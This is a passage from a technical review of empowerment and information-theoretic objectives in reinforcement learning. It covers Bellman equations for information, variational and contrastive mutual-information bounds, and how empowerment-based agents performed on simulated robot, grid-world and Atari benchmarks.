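If the algorithm optimises q but q cannot depend on any variable, the penalty becomes the mutual information between the agent's state and its actions. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) studies this case and uses a similar inner loop, with the same 1/M convergence rate. In a related formulation, from *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (Tiomkin and Tishby, 2017), q predicts each action from the previous state and action.

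| Choice of weights or decoder | What the information term does | Method |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | absent | ordinary value iteration |
| α = 0, exact decoder | rewards information from actions to outcomes | cumulative one-step empowerment |
| the same with γ = 0 | rewards it for a single step | one-step empowerment of each state |
| q(a given s), fixed in advance | penalises departures from a default policy | soft value iteration |
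| q uniform | rewards random actions | entropy-regularised learning, including SAC |
| q(a), optimised | penalises information from states to actions | mutual-information regularisation |
| q(a given the previous state and action), optimised | penalises new information from states to actions | first equation of Tiomkin and Tishby |

The joint objective and entropy-regularised learning coincide in worlds like the hub example, where each action reliably leads to a different result. They differ when actions have random or overlapping results. At the random teleporter, for instance, an entropy-regularised agent is still rewarded for varying its actions, but an empowerment agent is not.

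Some variants are not guaranteed to converge to a unique value. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) penalises the flow of information from states to actions, which depends on how often the agent visits each state as well as on the policy. Its algorithm therefore alternates between a forward pass that updates the visiting frequencies and a backward pass that updates the policy. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that any limit satisfies the necessary conditions for an optimum, which suboptimal solutions can also satisfy. In the equation of Leibfried and colleagues, the decoder sees the current state, so the maximisation is separate for each state and does not depend on the visiting frequencies.

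### The undiscounted version by Tiomkin and Tishby

Tiomkin and Tishby had derived Bellman equations for information two years earlier. They treat the agent and its environment as connected by two channels, one from states to actions and one from actions to states, and measure the information flow through each with directed information.

The first equation combines the channel from states to actions with a task reward. The agent minimises the information it uses while earning as much reward as possible, as if it could process only a few bits per step. In a maze with 625 cells, an agent that put enough weight on the reward took a short route through a narrow door, which required careful steering. With a tenth of that weight, it took a longer route that needed less precision.

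Their second equation concerns the channel from actions to states, which the agent wants to maximise. It is

V(s) = I(A; S′ | s) + the average of V(s′)

The optimal policy follows from the same two updates as above, with α = 0 and β = 1 but without discounting. To test it, Tiomkin and Tishby placed a firehouse in a grid city so that a fire engine could reach any block quickly. The map of directed information resembled a map of average shortest distances, and in a city without walls the best block was the same on both maps.

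They showed convergence in simulation but did not prove it. Without discounting, the contraction argument fails, because errors no longer have to shrink at each update. The values also keep growing as long as the agent can influence anything. In the hub world they would increase by about 1.45 bits per update forever, even after the policy had settled. A common remedy is to track only the differences from a reference state, and *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) proves that such a procedure converges when the decoder is a fixed prior.

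Tiomkin and Tishby left running both channels at once to future work, so they did not combine their task reward with empowerment. Leibfried and colleagues combined the two in one equation and added discounting, which makes the proof possible.

### Two neural versions

Robots have continuous states and actions, and their transition probabilities are seldom known. Leibfried and colleagues therefore built two algorithms that learn everything from experience. Both are actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) using learned estimates of value (the critic).

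The empowered actor-critic (EAC) follows the joint objective and trains networks for the policy, values, decoder and dynamics. Its information term compares the decoder's probability for an action with the policy's, using new actions and predicted outcomes instead of stored ones. EAC then updates the policy to favour actions with a high combined value of expected task return and this term weighted by β.

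Actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment (ACIE) follows the bonus objective. It trains one EAC agent with α = 0 and β = 1, so that agent ignores the task. A second agent receives the first agent's estimate of the transmitted information as a bonus. The second agent can use any reinforcement learning algorithm, and the experiments used SAC. The first agent learns from the experience the second collects, so only the second has to act in the environment.

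Neither version keeps the guarantees of the exact algorithm:

- The inner loop no longer converges before each value update.
- The decoder is a Gaussian whose parameters come from a network, and any error in it lowers the average reward, as Belikov derives.
- Errors in the dynamics network affect both the decoder and the reward.
- Outer updates need not shrink the error, since a change to a value network in one state also changes its output in others.

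ACIE also does not guarantee a fixed reward. The bonus is fixed only if the first agent has finished learning, so the second agent's reward drifts if the two train at the same time.

### What happened on simulated robots

Leibfried and colleagues tested both versions in MuJoCo, a physics simulator commonly used to benchmark robot control, on tasks ranging from pendulums to the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. The baselines were three widely used algorithms, SAC, DDPG and PPO. Each algorithm ran with ten random seeds per task and used the same network design to keep the comparison fair. They chose weights of α = 10 and β = 0.1 after trials on two of the tasks, so task reward counted 100 times as much as information.

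Both versions learned faster than the baselines early in training on the three pendulum tasks. EAC also had a clear early lead on Ant, and adding the ACIE bonus improved SAC on Hopper and Humanoid. EAC ended above DDPG and PPO on every task except Hopper. Neither version consistently beat SAC, the strongest baseline, and on some tasks the bonus did not help.

The reviewers of Leibfried and colleagues' paper found its theory more convincing than its experiments. One noticed that SAC scored only about 4,000 on HalfCheetah, a running task, compared with about 8,000 in the paper that introduced SAC. In the final version, Leibfried and colleagues attribute the gap to random seeds and point to others who had failed to reproduce the higher score. Another reviewer wrote that empowerment "seems to add little or even deteriorates the policies found by SAC", but raised the paper's score after they replied.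 The main learning curves show the best performance so far, which can never go down, although the paper also prints the raw curves.

Leibfried and colleagues suggest that the mixed results may come from a conflict between the two rewards. A task may give high reward in states of low empowerment, or low reward in states of high empowerment, so that the two rewards favour different actions. The rewarded room is such a case. But the experiments did not measure how empowered the rewarded states were, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A reviewer suggested another possible cause, errors in the learned dynamics and decoder.

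The tasks may also have limited any advantage over SAC. The dynamics network modelled outcomes as almost noiseless, with a standard deviation of 0.00001. If different actions reliably lead to different states, the information term is close to the entropy that SAC already rewards. Tasks where actions have random or overlapping outcomes would distinguish the two methods better.

### Later attempts to avoid the conflict

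Leibfried and colleagues suggested giving empowerment more weight early in training and the task more weight later. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, points out that an agent responds to a new weight only after relearning its values, which is difficult because the bonus also keeps changing. A bonus can also leave the agent with a final policy that is not the best for the task.

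Kobayashi therefore keeps empowerment out of the reward. SAC trains on the task alone, and empowerment influences only which actions the agent tries while it gathers data. At each step the policy proposes several actions, learned models estimate how much information each one would transmit, and the agent picks one, favouring high estimates. The strength of this preference can change at any moment without retraining. In the final tests the agent uses its task policy alone.

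Although empowerment never competed with the task reward in training, it helped only on some tasks, and the most useful amount varied between them. Strengthening the preference lowered performance in a cart-and-pole task that starts with the pole balanced, but raised it when a point mass had to find its way to a goal. On three locomotion tasks with eight seeds each, always choosing the highest-scoring action was best for a two-legged walker, while ignoring empowerment was best for a four-legged robot. Varying the preference between episodes gave the best results on the running task and came second on the walker.

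Other researchers have also combined empowerment with task reward. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) derives transmitted information and task reward from one general objective, which also covers other kinds of intrinsic motivation. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a causal analysis of how states and actions affect rewards, so that the agent's exploration takes the task into account. A reviewer of Leibfried and colleagues thought that empowerment was more likely to help across many tasks than within one. Schneider and colleagues later took this approach, training a policy on empowerment first and on the task afterwards, so that the agent never has to add the two rewards.

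## How does a variational bound let an agent learn the maximum?

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics cannot use Bayes' rule to work out which action led to an outcome, but it can train a decoder to guess, using the actions it has taken and the states that followed. The Barber–Agakov bound turns the accuracy of these guesses into a value that never exceeds the mutual information. The agent can raise this value towards its empowerment by improving the decoder and the source distribution together. Mohamed and Rezende used the bound to estimate empowerment from images. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) combined it with a learned model of the dynamics to control simulated robots.

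### From a divergence to a bound

On the action side, the mutual information is H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s). The agent chooses the source itself, so it can calculate the first term. The second depends on p(a | s, s′), the correct probability of each action given its result, which the agent doesn't know. Suppose it uses a decoder q(a | s, s′) instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's is never negative, so for every outcome s′

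Σ p(a | s, s′) log p(a | s, s′) ≥ Σ p(a | s, s′) log q(a | s, s′)

Averaged over outcomes, the left side is −H(A | S′, s). Replacing it with the right side, which is never larger, gives

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s, s′)

The right side of the inequality is the function F from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. That algorithm always uses the exact decoder, but the inequality also holds when the decoder is a partly trained neural network. The two sides differ by the average divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's, so a better decoder tightens the bound.

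In the earlier noisy choice, action 1 always leads to x, and action 2 leads to x or y with equal chance. With a uniform source, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. A cautious decoder might assign each action a probability of 50% after x and assign action 2 a probability of 90% after y, which gives a bound of 0.212 bits. An overconfident decoder might assign action 2 a probability of 100% after y, but assign action 1 a probability of 99% after x. Its bound is −0.67 bits, because action 2 leads to x in a quarter of all trials, and the decoder then assigns action 2 a probability of only 1%.

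Mutual information can't be negative, so a negative bound shows only that the decoder is poor. Barber and Agakov's *The IM Algorithm* (2003) is about communication, where the data fix the source and an engineer adjusts the channel, whereas in empowerment the environment fixes the channel and the agent adjusts the source. The paper also shows that, for a fixed source, raising the bound raises a lower limit on the probability of reconstructing the input correctly.

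### Why samples are enough

The dynamics affect the bound only by determining how often each outcome follows each action. An agent can therefore estimate the bound by acting and averaging over the outcomes it records, without calculating p(s′ | s, a). Writing the mutual information in terms of outcomes would instead require the logarithm of the probability of a particular next state, which is extremely hard to estimate when that state is a camera image.

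The bound gives a usable number only if the entropy of the input is known, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out. In many applications the input is data of unknown entropy, but an agent has an advantage because it generates the input itself.

However, the agent's average estimates the bound for the source it is trying to improve only if the agent draws its actions from that source. So it has to either carry out those actions or predict their results with a model.

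### Training the decoder

Mohamed and Rezende apply the bound to sequences of K actions. A convolutional network, a neural network commonly used for images, compresses the agent's current view into a vector of 100 numbers. The agent draws a sequence from its source and carries it out, and the network compresses the resulting view in the same way. The decoder then receives both vectors and learns to assign a higher probability to the sequence the agent took. This is maximum-likelihood training, a form of supervised learning, and it raises the average of log q in the bound.

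The decoder avoids listing every possible sequence by predicting one action at a time:

q(a₁, …, a_K | s, s′) = q(a₁ | s, s′) × q(a₂ | a₁, s, s′) × … × q(a_K | a_{K−1}, s, s′)

This saves computation but limits what the decoder can represent, because each prediction uses only the most recent of the earlier actions. Suppose an agent can only go north or stay, and after three steps it is one cell further north. If it stayed at the second step, the third action depends on whether it went north at the first, which the decoder isn't given when it predicts the third. With a uniform source, the best decoder of this form gives a bound of 1.31 bits, although the mutual information is 1.81 bits.

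The source can compensate for this weakness. If it always puts the northward steps first, the final cell identifies the whole sequence, and a decoder that also knows the step number can recover it exactly. Choosing among the four such sequences with equal probability makes both the bound and the mutual information 2 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. A limited decoder therefore need not make the maximum too low, if the agent finds a source whose sequences the decoder can recover.

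### Training the source and reading off the value

For a fixed decoder, the best source favours sequences that the decoder can recognise from their results:

p*(a | s) = exp(β u(s, a)) / Z(s)

Here a is a whole sequence, and u(s, a) is the average of log q(a | s, s′) over the outcomes of that sequence. Z(s) is the sum of exp(β u(s, a)) over all sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, this is the source update from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Substituting it back into the objective gives the estimate

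E(s) ≈ (1/β) log Z(s)

In the noisy choice with an exact decoder for the uniform source, the two weights are 0.667 and 0.577. Their sum is 1.244, so with β = 1 the estimate is log₂ 1.244, or 0.315 bits. This is between the 0.311 bits that the uniform source transmits and the 0.317 bits that the new source transmits.

Calculating Z(s) directly would mean scoring every sequence again. Mohamed and Rezende instead train two more networks. One represents a source h(a | s) whose probabilities already add up to 1, and which generates a sequence one action at a time. The other outputs a single number ψ(s) for each state. The agent adjusts both to minimise the squared error in

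log h(a | s) + ψ(s) ≈ β log q(a | s, s′)

Regression on individual outcomes tends towards their average, so it also estimates u(s, a) without a separate calculation. If the match is exact, h is the optimal source and ψ(s) equals log Z(s). The agent can then estimate its empowerment as ψ(s)/β with one pass through the network, without trying any action sequences.

The match is usually only approximate. If the training sequences come from h, the best-fitting ψ(s)/β is the value of the objective for h itself, so an imperfect source makes the estimate too low. But ψ is a neural network, and its own errors can make the estimate too high or too low, so the agent's reward is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

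The computation for the decoder and source grows in proportion to the number of actions and the horizon, while the computation for Blahut–Arimoto grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Why the entropy needs a limit

With continuous actions, an agent can always increase H(A | s) by spreading its actions more widely. The decoder should eventually remove the benefit of doing so, because it can't distinguish arbitrarily small differences in the results. But this correction is missing if the agent updates its source on recorded transitions, because the recorded outcomes don't change with the source and the only remaining incentive is to increase entropy. According to Karl and colleagues, this is why Mohamed and Rezende had to constrain the entropy. The squared-error training also helps, because it ties the source to the decoder.

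In some environments the capacity itself is infinite, so a limit is needed even with a perfect decoder. Barber and Agakov encountered a similar divergence when they optimised a noisy linear channel, so they limited the size of its coefficients. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) limits the power of the actions and adds noise to the sensor.

Mohamed and Rezende's limit also changes what the agent measures. When the limit takes effect, β is greater than 1, and with an exact decoder the objective becomes

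(1/β) H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

This gives less credit for variety but keeps the full penalty for ambiguity. In a deterministic world, it divides every empowerment value by β, so the ranking of states stays the same. With noise, the ranking can change. For example, one state might have two perfectly reliable actions, while another has four actions that each reach their own outcome 85% of the time and otherwise lead to one of the other three outcomes at random. The first state has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second has 1.15 bits, but with β = 2 the first scores 0.5 and the second only about 0.15.

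### Ways to act on the estimate

An estimate of empowerment doesn't by itself determine what the agent should do. Mohamed and Rezende list four options:

| Method | How the agent chooses actions | Separate from the source? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step greedy choice | takes the action with the highest expected empowerment in the next state | yes |
| Value iteration | maximises the discounted sum of empowerment over time | yes |
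| Shaping | receives the change in empowerment as a reward | yes |
| Acting from the source | draws its actions from the source distribution | no |

They used the greedy method in their experiments. It is the simplest, but it doesn't account for anything beyond the horizon of the empowerment estimate. An agent surrounded by states of equal empowerment has no reason to cross them, even if a much better region lies on the other side. Value iteration can give it a reason by propagating the value of that region back through the states in between.

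The effect of shaping depends on its exact form. The standard version pays γE(s′) − E(s) for each step. Over an endless run these payments cancel, leaving −E(s₀) for the starting state s₀ whatever the agent does. On its own this reward is useless, but it can speed up learning on a task without changing the best policy. If the reward is instead the plain difference E(s′) − E(s), the discounted total is

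(1 − γ) [E(s₁) + γE(s₂) + γ²E(s₃) + …] − E(s₀)

The starting value is fixed, so maximising this total leads to the same behaviour as value iteration on empowerment.

Acting from the source makes the agent explore widely but doesn't steer it towards empowered states. Mohamed and Rezende also warn that this approach has large variance, and they leave open which of the four methods to use.

The separation in the table is about how the agent acts on its estimate. While the agent is still learning that estimate, the algorithm collects data by executing action sequences drawn from the source.

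### How close the estimate came to the exact value

Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in grid worlds with at most 400 states, small enough to calculate the exact empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agent could move in four directions or stay, and it saw the world as 20-by-20-pixel images. The horizon was five steps, as in all their experiments.

The maps of estimated and exact empowerment looked alike in three layouts. Empowerment was highest at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near both doors in a two-room world. For the two-room world, the paper reports a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90 between the estimated and exact values.

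These two figures are inconsistent, because an R² of 0.90 for a straight line implies a correlation of about 0.95. The equation printed on the plot has a slope of 1, so the 1.00 is probably the slope. The line also lies 0.083 nats, or 0.12 bits, below the exact values. A constant error of this size would not affect the agent's choices, but the scatter around the line could.

Mohamed and Rezende conclude that the matching maps would lead to the same behaviour, because the choice of actions depends on where the maximum lies. This conclusion is too strong for a greedy agent, which compares neighbouring states at every step. A few local errors could stop it before it reaches the maximum, even if the map as a whole looks right.

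### Keys, lava and a predator

The other scenes had moving or changeable objects, and the paper gives no exact values for them. One set of scenes repeated an earlier experiment by Salge and colleagues with boxes in a room. Empowerment was low around a fixed box, which blocked the agent's way, but high near a box the agent could push. In the earlier experiment, a designer had to decide whether to include the box in the state. Here the agent saw the whole image, so it could take the box into account without a designer making that decision.

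In the key-and-door scene, a locked door separated two rooms. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. Near the key, the agent can choose whether to end up with it, which increases the number of distinguishable outcomes within the horizon.

In another scene, lava gradually filled a maze, and touching it reset the agent. The agent could move, stay still, or place a block in any of four directions. It repeatedly chose the action with the highest expected empowerment, which led it to wall off a corridor and protect itself. It also stopped the lava with bricks in a simpler corridor scene.

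In the last test, which used continuous physics, the agent and a predator were spheres rolling on a surface. The agent chose a force in two dimensions, and it received both spheres' positions, velocities and angular momenta instead of an image. If the predator caught it, the agent restarted at a random location, which it could not control, as with the teleporter in the first grid example. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

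The evidence for all of these behaviours is qualitative. The paper shows maps, paths and videos, but does not report how often the agent survived or how it compared with other methods. The scenes show that the estimate can produce sensible behaviour from images and in continuous physics, but not how reliably.

### Learning through a model of the dynamics

Karl and colleagues kept the same bound but changed how the source learns from it. Their method uses a differentiable model of the dynamics, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its action would change the next state. The source network generates an action from random noise, the model predicts the result, and the decoder estimates which action produced it. The gradient of the bound passes back through all three and indicates which changes to the source's actions would make their results easier to distinguish.

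The samples always come from the current source, so a wider spread of actions immediately makes the actions harder to decode, which helps to balance the reward for entropy. Mohamed and Rezende had described this kind of optimisation in an appendix, but left it out of their main method because they found their model-based versions less efficient.

A separate network represents the behaviour policy. The model predicts a route of T steps under this policy, and at each state along the route, one action sampled from the source gives an estimate of the one-step empowerment. The policy learns to maximise the sum of these estimates, with a penalty for straying too far from a standard normal distribution over actions. The gradient also passes through the predicted route, so the policy can learn to go through states with low empowerment to reach states with more.

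The source and the behaviour policy are separate networks trained in the same loop, so the policy's reward keeps changing until the source and decoder settle. After training, the agent needs only the policy, which runs fast enough for real-time control.

Karl and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems:

- **Pendulum.** The policy reliably swung the pole up and balanced it. The agent knew the equations of motion in this test, but had to learn the dynamics in the other three.
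- **One ball in a box.** The policy steered the ball towards the centre. With random actions, it tended to get stuck at the walls, which absorb any force towards them.
- **Four balls in a box.** Each ball had 40 laser distance readings as well as its position and velocity. The balls avoided the walls and stayed closer together than under random control, because a nearby ball causes larger changes in the readings. They also tended not to collide.
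- **Two-legged robot.** The policy learned to balance the robot from 24 sensor measurements. The usual reward for this robot pays for forward movement and penalises falling, a tilted head and excessive force. Empowerment produced the balancing without these terms, but not walking.

The results for the balls include measured distances from the walls and from each other. The balancing robot is shown only in pictures, without scores or a comparison with a controller trained for the task.

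Adding up one-step values could miss options that take several actions to develop. Karl and colleagues checked this by training the single ball with a 10-step horizon and the pendulum with a five-step horizon. The ball still spent its time in similar places, and the pendulum's upright position still had the highest value. These results support the shortcut in two simple systems, but neither system includes an object, such as a key, that becomes useful only several steps later.

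### When a loose bound changes the ranking

An agent that seeks empowerment mainly needs to know which states have more of it. A bound that is too low by the same amount everywhere still ranks the states correctly, but the ranking can be wrong if the gap between the bound and the true value varies between states. Suppose one state has an empowerment of 2 bits and a gap of 0.8, while its neighbour has 1.6 bits and a gap of 0.1. The estimates are then 1.2 and 1.5 bits, so the agent chooses the wrong state.

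*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* found such an error on a pendulum. When the input was images, Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give a high value to the upright position, which has the highest true empowerment. One plausible cause is that an untrained agent rarely holds the pole upright, so the decoder has few training examples from that position.

In this later comparison, Karl and colleagues' method produced a map close to the analytical solution when it received the pendulum's angle and speed. But its policy did not consistently stabilise the pole, although it had in their own experiment, so a map that looks right doesn't guarantee the right behaviour. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison and may have spent more effort tuning their own, but they tested all the methods on the same systems.

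A decoder can also make the estimate too high. The bound holds for the true average over outcomes, but an agent that evaluates its decoder on its training transitions may be measuring memorisation. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji et al.) reports that a decoder trained to identify each skill from its starting state and a later state "aggressively overfit" to the starting state. The paper's continuous-control agents performed better when the decoder trained on pairs of a current state and a later one, although the reward still used the skill's starting state.

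### The cost of a tighter bound

The decoder's errors matter especially when the agent compares possible changes to its behaviour. A decoder trained on the current behaviour gives a looser bound for any other behaviour, so the agent can undervalue a change that would transmit more information. In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) describe a remedy from their earlier work, in which the decoder takes the candidate behaviour as an input and is trained on samples from it.

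This gives a tighter bound but requires far more data. A single update may compare thousands of slightly altered policies, each needing its own samples. Collecting these samples in the real environment would be impractical, so the earlier algorithm relied on a simulator.

Levy and colleagues replace most of these samples with predictions from a model that works on compressed states. Their objective differs from the original bound but has the same maximum under certain conditions. In their tests, the agent learned roughly as many distinct skills as the version with a simulator.

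These problems extend well beyond Mohamed and Rezende's algorithm. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) lists eight skill-learning methods that adopted the same bound and notes that training the decoder by maximum likelihood is the common approach.

### A perfect decoder does not add feedback

Mohamed and Rezende's measure can understate an agent's control even with an exact decoder, because its action sequences are open-loop. In the XOR world, for instance, the bound can be tight at 0 bits, although an agent that sees the random bit before acting has complete control.

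Karl and colleagues partly avoid this by adding up one-step values along a route. Once the random bit is visible, the agent's one-step empowerment is 1 bit, and the policy receives credit for it. But the sum covers only choices at the states the policy visits, and their multi-step version again uses open-loop sequences.

Open-loop sequences are still used, for example in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, which calculates their capacity with a linear-Gaussian channel. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues instead apply a variational bound to skills that respond to what the agent observes. They argue that such skills are closer to what an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can do, since its policy also reacts at every step.

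## What if the reward uses only the information the current policy transmits?

Many researchers skip the search for the maximum. They train a single behaviour policy, estimate how much information its actions transmit, usually over one step, and give the agent that amount as a bonus on top of any task reward. The empowered actor-critic of Leibfried and colleagues works this way. The agent then needs one policy and one estimator, with no separate source distribution. However, the bonus measures effective empowerment, which can be far lower than the empowerment of the state.

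Belikov calls this quantity on-policy empowerment. A better decoder gives a more accurate estimate, but only changing the policy can bring the quantity itself closer to the capacity.

Suppose an agent has 18 actions, each with a different result, so its empowerment is log₂ 18, or 4.17 bits. It normally takes the action it values most, but in 10% of steps it picks one of the 18 uniformly at random. This policy transmits 0.84 bits. If the agent picks at random in 1% of steps, it transmits 0.12 bits. In a corridor with two directions, an agent with no preference between them transmits 1 bit. The bonus is therefore higher in the corridor, although the agent could do far more in the state with 18 actions.

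The bonus can still be useful, because the transmitted information can rise towards the capacity if the updates are small enough to avoid the oscillation that frozen rewards can cause. However, a task reward often pulls the policy towards one best action in each state, which works against this increase.

### Telling real pairs from shuffled pairs

A decoder learns from real transitions alone, but it has to assign a probability to every possible action. Two other estimators replace it with a critic, a network that assigns a score T to any pair of action and outcome. The critic learns to tell real pairs from shuffled pairs, which combine an action with an outcome drawn independently from the same state. If the agent's actions have no effect, real and shuffled pairs look the same.

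The Donsker–Varadhan bound turns these scores into an estimate:

I ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. For example, suppose two actions lead to two different states and the agent chooses them equally often. All real pairs match, but only half of the shuffled pairs do. A critic that scores matching pairs 1 and all others −1 yields 1 − 0.43 = 0.57 nats, or 0.82 bits. Scores of 2 and −2 yield 0.97 bits, close to the true value of 1 bit. Mutual Information Neural Estimation (MINE) trains a neural network to find such scores.

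The contrastive bound, also called InfoNCE, works like a multiple-choice test. From a batch of K real pairs, the critic has to match each action with its own outcome among all K outcomes:

I ≥ average of log [ e^T for the action's own outcome / average of e^T over all K outcomes ]

The average in the denominator includes the action's own outcome, so the ratio cannot exceed K and the bound cannot exceed log K. With a batch of K = 64, the bound is at most 6 bits, however much information the actions transmit.

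Both estimators need shuffled pairs from the same state, but an agent with continuous states almost never visits the same state twice. It therefore has to predict other outcomes with a model of the dynamics, or pair the observed outcome with new actions drawn from its policy.

### How much a small batch can show

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,024 action sequences, each with its own outcome, so it can transmit 10 bits. A shuffled pair of action sequence and outcome then matches once in 1,024 times. With a perfect critic, the average of e^T over shuffled pairs should be 1, and these rare matches contribute all of it. A batch of 64 shuffled pairs contains no match 94% of the time, and the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is then far too high.

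Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that the problem is general. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of this average over n shuffled pairs is at least

(e^I − 1)/n

with I in nats. The batch therefore has to grow exponentially with the information to keep the variance constant. The contrastive estimate varies much less, but its ceiling is fixed by the batch size.

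| Equally likely choices, each with its own outcome | True information | Variance of the average of e^T, 64 shuffled pairs | Contrastive ceiling, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.02 | 6 bits |
| 18 | 4.17 bits | 0.27 | 6 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 bits | 16 | 6 bits |

Both limits affect rewards for long action sequences or precise continuous actions, but have little effect on one-step rewards with a few discrete actions. A contrastive reward at its ceiling no longer distinguishes between states. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* also notes that the estimate MINE computes from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The paper proposes a family of bounds between the two extremes, which accept more variance in exchange for a higher ceiling, but finds no estimator with both low bias and low variance when the information is large and the batch is small.

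Song and Ermon tested whether estimators obey basic rules of mutual information, using images and copies with the lower part hidden. Two independent images should share twice as much information with their partial copies as one image does. But when much of each image was visible, adding the second image hardly increased the critic-based estimates. No estimator passed every test, including their own, which clips e^T to reduce variance. They conclude that when a method succeeds by maximising such an estimate, its success may have little to do with mutual information. This caution applies to any agent rewarded with such an estimate.

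### A bonus in Montezuma's Revenge

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. Kumar (2018), in *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation*, added a Donsker–Varadhan bonus to a DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. A fixed random network compressed four frames of the game into 64 numbers. A learned forward model supplied outcomes for the shuffled pairs by predicting the results of actions drawn from the policy.

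The agent with the bonus consistently left the first room and collected rewards, while a DQN trained on the game's score alone never scored. The evidence is a single plot from one game, with no report of how many runs it covers and no comparison with any other bonus. A baseline that never scores is easy to beat, and a curiosity bonus might have done as well.

Kumar's result may also be confounded. If the real pairs come from the game and the shuffled pairs from the forward model, the critic can separate them by detecting the model's errors, even where the agent's actions have no effect. The bonus would then be high in unfamiliar places and would work partly like curiosity. The result shows that an agent can learn with such a bonus, but it is weak evidence about empowerment.

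### Influence on objects

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards*, trained simulated robot arms to lift objects, with a task reward only when an object was above a certain height. The researchers reduced empowerment to a single step and trained the behaviour policy directly on the estimate. They counted only the object's state as the outcome, because otherwise an arm could earn the empowerment bonus by moving through empty space.

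This choice makes the bonus zero until the robot touches something. A random policy rarely does, so it produces little useful data for training the estimator. Dai and colleagues therefore began with a curiosity bonus for errors in predicting the object's motion. These errors are small while the object lies still. Once the average error passes a threshold, the robot is moving the object often enough to provide useful data, so the weight shifts from curiosity to empowerment.

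They compared three estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. With three-dimensional variables, 60,000 samples and an average mutual information of 0.87 nats, the decoder had a typical error of 0.14 nats, compared with 0.41 for a close relative of the Donsker–Varadhan bound and 0.32 for a critic trained as an ordinary classifier. On the robots, however, the decoder worked best only for the PR2, and the classifier worked best for the Fetch. With a perfect classifier, the critic's score equals log [p(a | s, s′) / π(a | s)], the same reward that an exact decoder gives.

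The Fetch robot had to lift a box, a cylinder and a sphere in separate tasks, each run with ten random seeds. The PR2 robot had to lift a box, with eight seeds. Without a bonus, the underlying algorithm, PPO, earned almost no reward on the three Fetch tasks. Across the four tasks, the empowerment agent learned to lift objects faster than agents with curiosity alone or with Disagreement, a bonus for outcomes that several models predict differently. Disagreement did better than empowerment on the Fetch's box after long training, but much worse on the cylinder and sphere. Only the empowerment agent learned to pick up the cylinder from above without knocking it over first.

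In a pick-and-place task, the empowerment method was compared with Hindsight Experience Replay, which learns from failed attempts by treating the place where the object ended up as the goal. Hindsight Experience Replay improved faster at first but levelled off at a success rate of about 50%. Half of the goals were on the table, so a robot could reach them by pushing the object. Three of the ten empowerment runs learned to lift the object and reached about 100%.

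These comparisons are much stronger evidence than Kumar's single plot. The curiosity and Disagreement agents also received their bonuses for the object alone, so the advantage doesn't come only from telling the agent which part of the world matters. But none of the comparisons tested empowerment without the curiosity phase, and the researchers chose the better estimator for each robot. The results support giving agents a bonus for controlling a chosen object, which is a much narrower claim than saying they benefit from seeking states of high empowerment.

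Dai and colleagues also reused old experience from a replay buffer. Stored rewards go out of date as the estimator improves, so the researchers recomputed a transition's reward each time the algorithm drew it. In the sphere task, this version needed far fewer samples to learn.

### Comparing two predictions

In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict the agent's next observation, one from the current observation alone and the other from the current observation and the action. The reward is the amount by which knowing the action lowers the prediction loss. The method uses neither a decoder nor a critic.

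If both losses were exact negative log-probabilities, this difference would be log [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)], the second form of the reward for transmitted information. In practice, each loss also includes a penalty for how much the network's internal code retains about its input. Massari and colleagues instead derive the link to empowerment from three assumptions about these codes, but they equate a loss that training minimises with an objective that training maximises. With the sign corrected, their assumptions imply a reward that *falls* as the code retains more information about the action. The log-probability argument is a better justification, although the penalty makes it only approximate.

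The experiments tested the reward in three small grid worlds where an agent received a point only for completing the task. The baseline was A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm. A curious agent received a reward for observations that were hard to compress. Each agent had ten runs per task. The table gives the average number of frames before an agent's mean reward first reached 1, counting unsolved runs as ten million frames.

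| Task | A2C | Curious agent | Empowerment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in the first of three rooms and find a goal in the third | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In the first task, the empowerment agent was ten times as fast as the baseline but half as fast as the curious agent. In the key-and-door task, there were no significant differences until the researchers removed one outlying run, after which the curious agent was faster than both others. In the last task, the empowerment agent was the fastest, though its lead over the baseline was only narrowly significant (p = 0.041).

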